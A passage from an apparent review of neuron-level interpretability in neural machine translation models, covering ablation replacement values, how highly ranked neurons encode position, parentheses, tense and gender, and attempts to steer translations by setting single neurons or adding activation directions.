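Replacing each neuron with its mean would be an easy check on the translation results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean replacement and resampling remove only the information that varies between inputs, so a constant offset would stay in place. The check would tell us most about neurons whose mean is far from zero. The position neuron's mean is probably close to zero, so the decoder would get almost the same false signal as if the neuron were set to zero. Resampling would use only values that occur naturally, which is why *The Hydra Effect* considers it probably the most principled choice, but it could signal to the decoder that the first word of a sentence is at the end.

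In their networks for small colour photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One likely reason is that those networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Zero then normally means that a feature is absent, while the mean indicates a weak version of it in every image. LSTM neurons can output positive or negative values, so zero has no such meaning for them.

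Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiment, replacing activations with their means instead of zeros. In five of the seven models, the mean activations were very close to zero, and the losses under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2 XL, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Using means also changed the random baseline. Averaged over all the models, replacing the chosen units with means caused a loss of 7.88 points, while doing the same to random units caused a loss of 5.82. The difference between chosen and random units was therefore 2.06 points, down from 5.93 with zeros.

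Other recent comparisons of replacement values have given mixed results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five attention heads in a Llama model lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 points when means did. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeros, means and values from altered inputs in a 32-billion-parameter model. With all three, disabling the neurons selected for a task's own domain reduced performance on that task more than disabling those selected for other domains.

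By contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros too aggressive, because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that, in models that score chatbot answers, means gave more variable results than zeros.

In most of these studies, changing the replacement value does not change which group of components is more important, but it can greatly change the size of the damage. The gap between the top and bottom neurons in the translation models is so wide that it would probably also remain with a different replacement value. The loss might not stay at 15 to 20 BLEU points, however, since some of it may come from abnormal inputs to the decoder. Li and Janson's method could separate that part of the loss from the rest with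 little computation, because erasing 50 neurons would mean fitting only 50 constants.

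## What do the highly ranked neurons respond to?

The erasure tests show that the decoder relies on the top-ranked neurons, but not what information it gets from them. To find out, Bau and colleagues coloured the words of test sentences by a neuron's activation, red for positive and blue for negative, and looked for a pattern. Where they could, they supported the patterns they saw with one of two simple measures.

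### Variance explained and F1

The first measure shows how much of a neuron's variation disappears once we know some property of the word, such as its position in the sentence. We group the test words by the property and compare the variance inside the groups with the total:

```
explained = 1 − (average variance within groups) / (total variance)
```

Suppose a neuron takes the values −0.8, 0 and 0.7 on a three-word sentence and −0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 on another. The averages for positions 1, 2 and 3 are −0.7, 0.1 and 0.6. Each value differs from the average for its position by 0.1, so the squared deviations add up to 0.06. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 0 add up to 1.78, so position explains 97% of the variance.

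For word identity, each distinct word is a group. If word identity explains 95% of a neuron's variance, the neuron has nearly the same value whenever the same word occurs, whatever the context. Words that occur only once inflate this percentage because they have no variance within their group. The effect is small, since one of the top neurons gets only 6%. The percentages for position and word identity can add up to more than 100% because some words occur more often in certain positions. For example, a full stop rarely comes early in a sentence.

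The other measure is for labels such as "inside parentheses". Bau and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of a neuron's activation on the words with each label, then used these to predict each word's label from that activation alone. If a neuron averages 0.6 inside parentheses and −0.2 outside, with the same variance, and we treat both labels as equally likely, the classifier predicts "inside" for every activation above 0.2.

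They scored most of these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the classifier finds):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If 1,000 words are inside parentheses and the classifier labels 900 words as inside, 600 of them correctly, then precision is 0.67, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.63. Accuracy would be misleading because most words are outside parentheses, so a classifier that always predicts "outside" would be highly accurate but have an F1 of zero.

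### The ranking method shapes the list

For one English-to-Spanish model, Bau and colleagues published the top 20 neurons from each ranking, or the top 20 directions for SVCCA, with both percentages. Sorting these by what explains at least half of their variance gives the following counts:

| Explains at least half of the variance | MaxCorr | MinCorr | LinReg | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
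| Word identity | 9 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Neither | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Seven neurons appear in the top 20 of all three rankings, MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg. Four of them respond to position and three to conjunctions or punctuation. Position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, which ranks first in MaxCorr and LinReg and second in MinCorr. Word identity explains 94% of the variance of neuron 260, which responds to "and", "or", "well" and "addition" and is in the top three of every ranking.

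LinReg and SVCCA, which combine many neurons, mostly find word identity. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that information about the current word is often distributed over several neurons, while position is simple enough to fit in a few. Another explanation is that any encoder has to identify the current word, so a regression on its whole vector can predict a neuron that depends only on that word. These neurons also respond mainly to very common words, such as "the", "of" and the comma, which make up a large part of any text and so strongly affect the regression.

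To rank highly under MinCorr, a neuron needs a reasonable match in all 17 other models, including the three that only copy English. The top 20 has neurons for position, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation, plus neurons 46 and 126, which Bau and colleagues marked as unknown. It has none for grammatical number, gender or tense.

The seven MaxCorr neurons that neither property explains are the most interesting linguistically. Three mark noun phrases, and the others respond to parentheses, dates, verbs with their auxiliaries, and the few words after "and" or "or". All seven depend on the surrounding words. MaxCorr needs only one good match in one other model, so it can find neurons that some models lack.

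MaxCorr also found neurons for grammatical properties of single words. Neuron 120 detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85. Neuron 269 is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures" and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects". English nouns have no grammatical gender, but the Spanish translations of the first three are feminine and those of the last three are masculine. The encoder has therefore learned something about Spanish gender, although its input is only English.

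The descriptions are partly guesswork. Bau and colleagues describe neuron 228 as "unknown" in one list and as a possible determiner neuron in another. Word identity explains over 80% of the variance of neurons 332 and 324, so they respond consistently to particular words, but nobody found a rule connecting those words.

### Why position is easy to encode

An LSTM can count words with a single neuron. If the forget gate stays at 1 and each word adds 0.05 to the memory, the memory is 0.05n after n words. With the output gate at 1, the neuron's activation is tanh(0.05n), which is 0.46 after 10 words, 0.76 after 20 and 0.96 after 40. The activation rises more slowly as n grows, so this neuron would distinguish early positions better than late ones.

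LSTMs learn to count when it helps. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained a network with 100 units to recall the middle item of a sequence of 300. The network's memory vector predicted the current step number with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.998. That result uses the whole memory vector, so it doesn't show that a single unit did the counting. In the English-to-Spanish encoder, at least 13 of the 500 neurons mostly track position, which is more than a simple counter would need.

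### Parentheses and noun phrases

In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron that best detects words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. The best of these neurons was in an English-to-Russian model and had an F1 of 0.81, while the second-best neuron in that model reached only 0.15. In 13 of the 15 models, the best parenthesis neuron was among the top 38 of 500 in the MaxCorr ranking. If the ranking were unrelated to parentheses, we'd expect this in about one model.

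The two exceptions are the third English-to-French model, where the neuron ranks 228th, and the first English-to-Arabic model, where it ranks 85th. These models also have the weakest parenthesis neurons, with F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.45, and their second-best neurons score almost as high, at 0.33 and 0.41. In their first draft, Bau and colleagues named different neurons as the best in both models, which could easily happen if none stands out. MaxCorr seems to miss information about parentheses when a model spreads it over several neurons.

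Noun phrases are a harder test because the same word can begin a phrase in one sentence and continue it in another. "Regional" begins the phrase "Regional Service Centre" but continues "the Regional Service Centre". The classifier had to label each word as beginning a noun phrase, continuing one or falling outside one. The best neuron in each model was 64% to 78% accurate. In one English-to-Spanish model, that neuron was positive on the first word of a phrase and negative on the rest.

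These are the median ranks of the best neurons over the 15 models:

| Property | MaxCorr | MinCorr | LinReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 12 | 60 | 45 |
| Noun phrases | 25 | 63 | 111 |

A ranking unrelated to these neurons would give them a median rank of about 250, so all three methods rank them higher than chance would, and MaxCorr ranks them highest. This check is useful because the researchers used labels to find the neurons before looking up their ranks.

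The accuracies for noun phrases are harder to judge, since Bau and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common label. In the first English-to-Spanish model, even the 15th-best neuron was 62% accurate, so the 64% to 67% accuracy of the best neurons in the Russian and Chinese models may not mean much. In all nine models that translate into Spanish, French or Arabic, the best neuron was at least 70% accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that these three languages have a definite article, which the decoder has to place at the start of a noun phrase, while Russian and Chinese have none.

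### Numbers that open a sentence

One neuron that MaxCorr ranked highly has a strong negative activation on numbers at the start of a sentence, but not on numbers elsewhere or on other opening words. Bau and colleagues think it captures the start of list items. They point out that it would be hard to think of this combination in advance and train a classifier for it, so a method that starts from a list of linguistic labels would probably have missed it.

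A neuron that responds to a combination like this can also get modest percentages when we measure one property at a time. Suppose a text has sentences of 25 words, one in ten sentences opens with a number, and each number occurs at the start of a sentence half the time. If a neuron is −1 on the opening numbers and 0 on all other words, position explains only 10% of its variance and word identity 50%, although the two together determine its value completely. Some neurons with modest percentages in the published lists may therefore have a clear function.

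Other neurons in the top 30 for an English-to-Arabic model respond to dates. One is especially sensitive to month names. Another responds to years such as "2015", but also to "7439th" and "10.15", so it seems to detect four digits in a row. The models' character-based word vectors make such patterns easy to detect.

### The tense neuron

To find neurons for tense, Bau and colleagues automatically labelled the verbs in the test set and tested how well each neuron predicted the labels. One of the best predictors was neuron 8 in the first English-to-Arabic model. Its activation is positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes", "recalls" and "commemorate", and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published", "disbursed" and "held".

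They took its response to "held" as a sign that it uses context as well as endings like "-ed". But "held" is nearly always a past form, so an encoder could learn the tense from the word alone. Verbs like "put", which look the same in both tenses, would test this better. The neuron's mistakes suggest that it relies heavily on spelling. It is weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", which end in "s" like many present-tense verbs, and also positive on "Spreads" used as a noun.

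These are the neurons in the 17 other models that correlate most strongly with neuron 8. The last column gives each neuron's rank as a predictor of tense among the 500 neurons in its own model:

| Target language, model | Neuron | Correlation | F1 for tense | Rank for tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Arabic 2 | 303 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 |
| Arabic 3 | 108 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1 |
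| Spanish 1 | 114 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Spanish 2 | 282 | −0.36 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Spanish 3 | 255 | −0.22 | 0.26 | 8 |
| French 1 | 314 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1 |
| French 2 | 333 | −0.58 | 0.61 | 2 |
| French 3 | 399 | −0.69 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Russian 1 | 330 | −0.39 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Russian 2 | 489 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 27 |
| Russian 3 | 397 | −0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Chinese 1 | 383 | −0.51 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Chinese 2 | 451 | −0.18 | 0.29 | 2 |
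| Chinese 3 | 165 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 6 |
| English 1 (copying) | 180 | −0.03 | 0 | 471 |
| English 2 (copying) | 24 | −0.19 | 0 | 319 |
| English 3 (copying) | 486 | −0.33 | 0.51 | 1 |

In 13 of the 14 other translation models, the matched neuron is among the ten best predictors of tense, and in seven it is the best. The matching used no labels, so this is good evidence that separately trained models develop similar tense neurons. It's less clear that those neurons are among the most widely shared, because the first English-to-Spanish model's tense neuron, number 114, isn't in the top 20 for MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg.

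### Does the target language matter for tense?

Bau and colleagues drew two further conclusions from these matches. They suggested that tense emerges in a real translation model but not in one that only learns to copy. They also noted that the Chinese correlations are somewhat lower and suggested that this may be because Chinese has no explicit tense marking, so the encoder doesn't need to pay as much attention to tense. Averaging the matches for each language, with the signs ignored, gives these figures:

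| Target language | Average correlation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two other models) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| English (copying) | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The figures don't support the explanation for Chinese. Spanish consistently marks tense on its verbs, but its average correlation is only 0.05 higher than that of Chinese. Models for the same language vary so much that a difference of about 0.14 between two languages would not be unusual. French has a much higher correlation than Chinese, but it exceeds Spanish and Russian, which also mark tense, by almost as much. The comparison also starts from a neuron in an Arabic model and covers all words, not just verbs, so a low correlation may only mean that a model's tense neuron behaves differently on nouns.

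The evidence for a difference between translating and copying is better, but the third of the three copying models is a clear exception. Its closest match to neuron 8 has a correlation of −0.33, as strong as the Chinese average, and is the best tense predictor in that model, with an F1 of 0.51. A copying model has to output "supported" and not "supports", so distinguishing the two forms is of some use. The other two copying models have no close match, but the information could still be spread across many neurons. If the 500 neurons of the first model were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.03 with neuron 8, together they would explain 45% of its variance.

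Studies of whole vectors offer a broader test. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same United Nations collection and the same target languages, with four-layer encoders trained on 2 million sentences. They trained classifiers on the top layer to predict parts of speech and semantic tags, which include tense. These are the accuracies in per cent:

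| Labels | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | English (copying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Semantic tags | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |

The copying encoder is far behind on both tasks, even though it reproduces its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6. On semantic tags it barely beats the 82.0% we'd get by giving each word its most frequent tag. The Chinese encoder is only slightly behind the other translation encoders. The figures for tense tags are averages over the target languages, so we can't tell from them whether Chinese lags on tense in particular.

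Some evidence also goes against the idea that an encoder learns less grammar when the target language marks less. In their earlier study of word structure, Belinkov and colleagues translated the same Arabic sentences into English, German and Hebrew. The encoder's vectors were best for predicting Arabic morphology when the target was English, which has the simplest morphology of the three, and worst when it was Hebrew. With character-based word vectors, accuracy was 81.66% for English and 79.66% for Hebrew. This may be because the English model was better at translating. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) likewise finds that better translation models produce better representations, except for the copying model, and describes the effect of the target language as small.

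### A couple of neurons or several dozen?

Dalvi and colleagues used their classifier's weights to estimate how widely each property is spread across a translation encoder's neurons. For every label, they counted how many neurons, starting with those with the largest weights, make up 25% of the label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons, and locations were also spread across many neurons. Sentence-end markers, German postpositions and question adverbs such as "when" needed fewer than ten, and months needed only a couple.

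They describe this as a difference between open classes, which constantly gain new words, and closed classes, which have a small, fixed set. The number of words in each class may explain most of the difference, since a classifier can detect months by recognising twelve words but has to recognise thousands to detect nouns. The count may therefore reflect vocabulary size more than how the encoder organises grammar.

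The L1 penalty may add to the contrast. A rare label like "month" has few examples to offset the penalty, so fewer of its weights stay nonzero. This can't be the whole explanation, since sentence-end markers are very common and still need few neurons.

Identifying an open class doesn't always take many neurons. The plural neuron that Bau and colleagues found reaches an F1 of 0.85 by itself, although there are thousands of plural nouns. Most of them end in "s", and the encoder takes characters as input. Adjectives have no such common ending, and the best single neuron for them in the same model reaches only 0.56.

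Some individual neurons have roles that are easy to recognise. In an English-to-French model, Dalvi and colleagues found that nine of the ten words that most activate neuron 1925 are months, and the tenth is "presidential". Neuron 1960 responds most to negations such as "no", "not" and "neither", but its top ten also includes "whether" and "appeal". Neuron 1902 is strongly positive on the present-tense verb "Supports" and strongly negative on the past form "misappropriated", much like the tense neuron that Bau and colleagues found. A list of ten words shows only a neuron's strongest responses, so the neuron may also respond moderately to many unrelated words.

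### Neurons shared between properties

Dalvi and colleagues compared the top neurons for different labels and found that all kinds of adjectives shared some neurons, while others were specific to comparatives or superlatives. In French, several neurons for particular future forms, such as the third person singular and plural, corresponded to a single neuron for the general future-tense tag. They concluded that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties and distributes its neurons accordingly.

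However, the labels already form a hierarchy. Every verb tagged "future, third person singular" in one set is also tagged "future" in the other, so classifiers for the two tags will tend to use the same neurons even if the encoder has no hierarchy of its own. Dalvi and colleagues also don't report how many neurons the labels share. Two random lists of 40 neurons out of 2,000 would have about one in common, so even a modest overlap would be more than chance, but it could come from the labels' hierarchy.

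### Where the two methods agree

Dalvi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The neurons it ranked highest for position were the same ones that cross-model correlation had ranked highly. Many of the other top neurons from cross-model correlation responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation, as did neurons in Bau and colleagues' lists.

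The paper gives no figure for the overall overlap between the two rankings. Position is probably the easiest property for both rankings to capture, because word-counting neurons correlate well across models and a linear classifier can read position directly from their values. The high MaxCorr ranks of the parenthesis and noun-phrase neurons are stronger evidence of overlap, because both properties depend on sentence structure and the figures cover 15 models.

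## Can changing single neurons control the tense or gender of a translation?

Erasing a neuron can show that the decoder needs it, but not that we can use it to get a different translation. To test this, Bau and colleagues also set one or a few neurons to a new value at a single source word and checked whether that word's translation changed from past to present tense, from plural to singular, or from one gender to the other.

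The motive for controlling gender was gender bias in translation. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but in September 2018 Google Translate turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Google soon began to offer both versions. If we know the person's gender from another source, such as the document's metadata, a gender neuron might let us pass it on to the model.

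### The protocol

The experiment has five steps:

1. Label the tense, number or gender of words in a set of source sentences and their reference translations, using an automatic tagger.
2. Match each source word to its translation with a word-alignment program, trained on 2 million United Nations sentences.
3. For every neuron in the encoder, fit a simple classifier that predicts the label of the translated word from the neuron's activation on the source word.
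4. Take each source word with a given label, such as "past". Run the encoder, set the best one or more neurons from step 3 to a new value α on that word, and run the decoder.
5. Tag and align the new translation. The change is a success if the source word now aligns with a target word that has the desired label.

The classifier predicts the label of the translated word because English often doesn't mark the property, as with the gender of nouns.

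Step 3 picks neurons using labels rather than agreement between models, so the success rates don't test cross-model correlation. The printed examples for tense are a partial exception, because they use the cross-model matches of the tense neuron in the English-to-Arabic model. Bau and colleagues don't report how highly MaxCorr ranks the neurons they changed.

As in the erasure tests, we change the neurons after the encoder has finished, so changing one word's vector doesn't affect the others. If we change a number neuron on "parties" in "the parties are ready", the vector for "are" may still mark the plural.

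### Choosing the new value

Bau and colleagues calculate the new value from two averages:

```
α = µ₁ + β (µ₁ − µ₂)
```

µ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the original property, and µ₂ is its mean activation for the target property. The number β sets the strength of the change.

As printed, the formula moves the neuron away from the target tense when β is positive. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on verbs translated in the past tense and 0.3 on verbs translated in the present, and we want to change past to present. With β = 0, the formula gives −0.4, the average for the past. With β = −1, it gives −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, the average for the present. With β = 1, it gives −1.1, which is further from the present average than −0.4 is.

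The definition probably swaps "from" and "to". If µ₁ is the mean for the target property, β = 0 gives exactly that mean and a positive β overshoots it, which seems a more natural design. The swap wouldn't affect the results, because every α corresponds to some β and Bau and colleagues report them by α.

### How often it works

For tense, they changed a single neuron in an English-to-Spanish model. These are the numbers of source words by the tense of their translation after the change, using the value of α that worked best:

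| Direction | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

In both directions, only 7% to 8% of the words kept just their original tense. Changing the neuron usually removes the original tense but is less reliable at producing the other one. The translation had neither tense for 25% of the past verbs and 42% of the present ones. Among words that ended up with exactly one tense, the success rates are 91% and 86%, so most of the gap between the two directions comes from words that lost their tense.

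Bau and colleagues call these losses a partial success. That is fair if the decoder replaced a verb with a noun, as in "the committee's support for the efforts". But the same count would include verbs that the decoder left out or translated as nonsense, and verbs that the aligner matched incorrectly. Some verbs would also have an untensed translation without any intervention, and the table doesn't give the same count for unmodified translations.

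The other properties were harder to control. The best success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with the top five neurons, and changing more neurons didn't help.

At the best setting for tense, the changes lower BLEU by about 2 points, whereas erasing 50 neurons lowers it by 15 to 20. Part of the 2-point drop comes from successful changes, which BLEU counts as errors because the reference translation keeps the original tense.

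### Tense in five languages

Bau and colleagues also show translations of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" that they produced by changing the tense neuron on "supported". They describe their examples as cherry-picked.

| Target language | New value | Original verb | New verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10 | past | present |
| French | −20 | a appuyé | appuie |
| Spanish | −3 | apoyó | apoyaba (imperfect) |
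| Spanish | 0 | apoyó | apoya |
| Russian | −1 | поддержал | поддерживает |
| Chinese | −50 | 支持 | 正在支持 ("is supporting") |

The decoder adapts the rest of the sentence well. In French, it drops the auxiliary verb "a" and conjugates the main verb. In Russian, the original verb is perfective, and perfective verbs have no present tense, so the decoder switches to the imperfective verb. In Arabic, it changes the phrasing to "the efforts that the authorities invest".

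An LSTM neuron's activation always lies between −1 and 1, so the encoder could never produce 10, −20 or −50 itself. Such extreme values may be needed partly because attention mixes the verb's vector with the others before the decoder receives it. If the verb has a weight of 0.6, changing its neuron by 0.7 changes that neuron's value in the mixture by only 0.42.

Extreme values can also affect target words that barely attend to the verb. With the verb's neuron set to −50, a target word that gives the verb an attention weight of only 0.02 still gets −1 from it, as much as if the neuron were at its limit of −1 on every source word. The Chinese and French examples therefore show that setting one neuron to an extreme value can change the tense, but they don't show that the model normally uses that neuron to choose it.

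Bau and colleagues link the large value needed for Chinese to the fact that Chinese doesn't usually mark tense. This explanation is plausible, but French does mark tense and needed −20, while Russian needed only −1. The value needed also depends on how much weight the decoder gives the neuron, which can vary between trained models. Strictly speaking, the change in the Chinese sentence is one of aspect (whether an event is complete, ongoing or repeated) rather than tense, because the added word 正在 marks an action in progress.

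They also describe the Spanish results as a transition from past to imperfect to present, but the activation values don't follow that order. The unmodified activation, which gives the past, lies between −1 and 1, and the present appears at 0. The imperfect appears at −3, which is below both rather than between them. It may just be what the decoder produces when given a value the neuron can't produce.

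### Number and gender in Spanish

For number, Bau and colleagues changed a neuron that is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. These are the translations of "The interested parties":

| New value | Translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | plural |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | singular |
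| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | singular |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | singular |

At 0.125, the translation changes as intended, to "the interested party". The article and adjective change along with the noun, which Bau and colleagues attribute to the decoder's strong language model. At 0.25 the noun changes to "question", and from 0.5 the translation is nonsense ("great useful"), although all these values are within the neuron's normal range. The protocol checks only whether the aligned word has the right label, so it could count the nonsense as a success.

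The gender examples use a neuron from the same model that is negative on masculine nouns and positive on feminine ones. Setting it to −0.25 changes "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interados" (the last word is printed without its middle syllable). Setting it to −1 changes "Cuestiones relativas a la información" ("questions relating to information") to "Temas relativos a la información". In both cases, the decoder replaces a feminine noun with a masculine one of similar meaning. "Temas" is a good translation, but the first replacement changes the meaning because "partidos" usually means political parties.

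None of these examples involves the gender of a person. The model can replace the feminine "cuestiones" with the masculine "temas" because the two words are synonyms. To correct the translation of "doctor", it would have to keep the noun's meaning and change its form, from "el doctor" to "la doctora". Bau and colleagues wanted to take a modest step towards reducing gender bias, but their examples don't test words like "doctor" and "nurse".

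### Why is gender harder to control than tense?

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are distributed over more neurons than tense, but their experiment measured only how difficult these properties are to control. Later work sometimes treats the conjecture as a result. For example, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) write in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* that Bau and colleagues' findings showed gender to be widely distributed across the network, and that this made control very difficult.

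Some independent evidence supports the conjecture. Two uncorrelated directions in SVCCA's top 20 for an English-to-Spanish model seem to detect the gender of Spanish nouns, so gender probably occupies more than one dimension. But neuron 269 alone separates many English nouns by the gender of their Spanish translations. And if gender were simply spread over many neurons, we'd expect changing more than five to help, at least until the distortion became too great.

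Another explanation is that Spanish verbs have both past and present forms, but most nouns for things have only one gender. The word for "island", "isla", is always feminine, and no change to the encoder can make it masculine. The decoder can only substitute a masculine near-synonym, and often there isn't one. In United Nations text, where nouns such as "measures" and "principles" are common, this would keep the success rate low however the encoder represents gender.

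It may also explain the swap to "partidos". The decoder produces the article before the noun, so if the changed neuron makes it choose "los" instead of "las", the noun must be masculine to agree.

This explanation works less well for number, because nearly all Spanish nouns have a singular and a plural. The 37% success rate must have another cause. Perhaps number is encoded across many neurons, or the vectors of neighbouring words still contain it. Testing gender control only on nouns with two forms, such as "doctor" and "doctora", would separate the grammatical explanation from the others.

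Some of the 21% may not come from the intervention. If the labels come from the reference translation, an unmodified model that chose "cuestiones" where the reference has "temas" would count as having changed the gender. The right baseline is therefore the rate with no change to the neurons, which may be well above zero for gender.

### Tracing gender through GPT-2

Belinkov returned to the problem with Vig, Gehrmann and others in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), this time using sentences about nurses and doctors and a transformer language model, GPT-2. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They measured bias, y, as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it.

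For this example, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y = 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y = 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find out how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". The resulting change in y is the neuron's indirect effect. Medical researchers use this method, called causal mediation analysis, to separate, for example, a drug's direct effect on a patient from the effect of the aspirin the patient takes for the drug's side effects. The new value is always one that the model produces for a real word, unlike the constants in the translation experiments.

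The test used 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing the top 4% of neurons together (about 400 of 10,000) had as much effect as changing all of them. Of these top neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. *What Changed?* (2022) found the same concentration, and the neurons in these two layers also changed most in behaviour when the models were trained further.

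The early neurons may matter because they identify the word, not because they specialise in gender. Replacing every coordinate of the embedding for "nurse" with the corresponding value for "man" changes the input word to "man", and replacing a large share of them partly changes the word.

In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing single neurons added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. If so, changing one neuron is a poor way to control gender in these models.

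However, a proportional measure can produce this pattern without any interaction. Suppose 100 neurons each raise y by 5%, regardless of the others. Their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply y by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, for an effect of 130. In the smallest model, the actual figures were 6.8 and 130.9. The gap in the larger models is wider than this calculation predicts, so some of the synergy may be real. Vig and colleagues also report that their results are robust to other measures. With or without interaction, many small changes can combine into a large one, which favours changing neurons together.

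### Directions instead of neurons

Later work mostly steers models by moving the whole activation vector in some direction. Changing one neuron is a special case where that direction has a single nonzero coordinate.

Suppose a decoder determines tense by adding up the values of 25 neurons, each of which averages −0.1 on past verbs and 0.1 on present ones. The sum is then −2.5 for the past and 2.5 for the present. To change past to present, we could raise all 25 neurons by 0.2, which keeps each at a normal value. To do it with one neuron, we'd have to set it to 4.9, far outside its range. We'd expect extreme values like those in the French and Chinese examples if tense is spread across many neurons in this way.

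Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, used directions to control tense and aspect in English, with two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They worked out a direction for each tense and aspect from labelled sentences. For the past tense, with the mean µ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations on past-tense sentences, it is:

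```
d = Σ⁺µ / ‖Σ⁺µ‖
```

Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ, which stands in for the inverse when Σ doesn't have one. It gives less weight to directions in which these sentences differ a lot among themselves. The division makes the length of d equal to 1. At every step of writing, they added α·d to the model's vector in one layer:

```
h  ←  h + α d
```

They tried this on three tasks, in which the model had to write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, or convert one to a different tense or aspect. To score an output, they fed it back into the unsteered model and used a probe to classify its tense or aspect. They counted only outputs that contained a verb and weren't excessively repetitive.

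For freely written sentences, steering tense succeeded 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, while steering aspect succeeded 66% of the time in Llama and 51% in Qwen. In the tasks that supplied a sentence, the highest success rate was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the lowest was 18%, for aspect. Like the translation figures, these are the best results from a search over settings.

Steering had considerable side effects. Steering Llama towards the present turned a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean into one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. In the repetition task, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else." The average similarity between steered and unsteered sentences was 0.56 for free writing, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion, so the content changed less when the task specified what to write.

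In a small set of examples, steering worked best just before the model wrote the verb. Steering for longer could ruin the sentence, turning "It is snowing" into "It was a day". The translation experiments may have had an advantage because Bau and colleagues changed the vector of one source word. Attention passes that vector on mainly when the decoder is translating that word, so the change takes effect at about the right time.

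| Study | What they changed | Property | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | 1 neuron | Past to present | 67% | Tense lost in 25% of cases; about 2 BLEU points |
| Bau and colleagues | 1 neuron | Present to past | 49% | Tense lost in 42% of cases |
| Bau and colleagues | 5 neurons | Number | 37% | Wrong nouns and nonsense at higher values |
| Bau and colleagues | 5 neurons | Gender | 21% | Near-synonyms, some with the wrong meaning |
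| Klerings and colleagues | 1 direction | Tense, free writing | 94–96% | Frequent changes of topic |
| Klerings and colleagues | 1 direction | Aspect, free writing | 51–66% | Frequent changes of topic |
| Klerings and colleagues | 1 or 2 directions | Tense or aspect, given sentence | 18–73% | Smaller changes of content |

The results for free writing look far better than those for translation, but free writing has no original tense to override. Tasks that start from a given sentence are closer to translation, and on those the best direction did about as well as the single LSTM neuron. The models, languages and scoring rules all differ, so these results don't show which method is better. Someone would have to test both in the same translation model. This is possible with an LSTM encoder, because adding a direction to its vectors is as easy as changing a coordinate.

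### The gender of people

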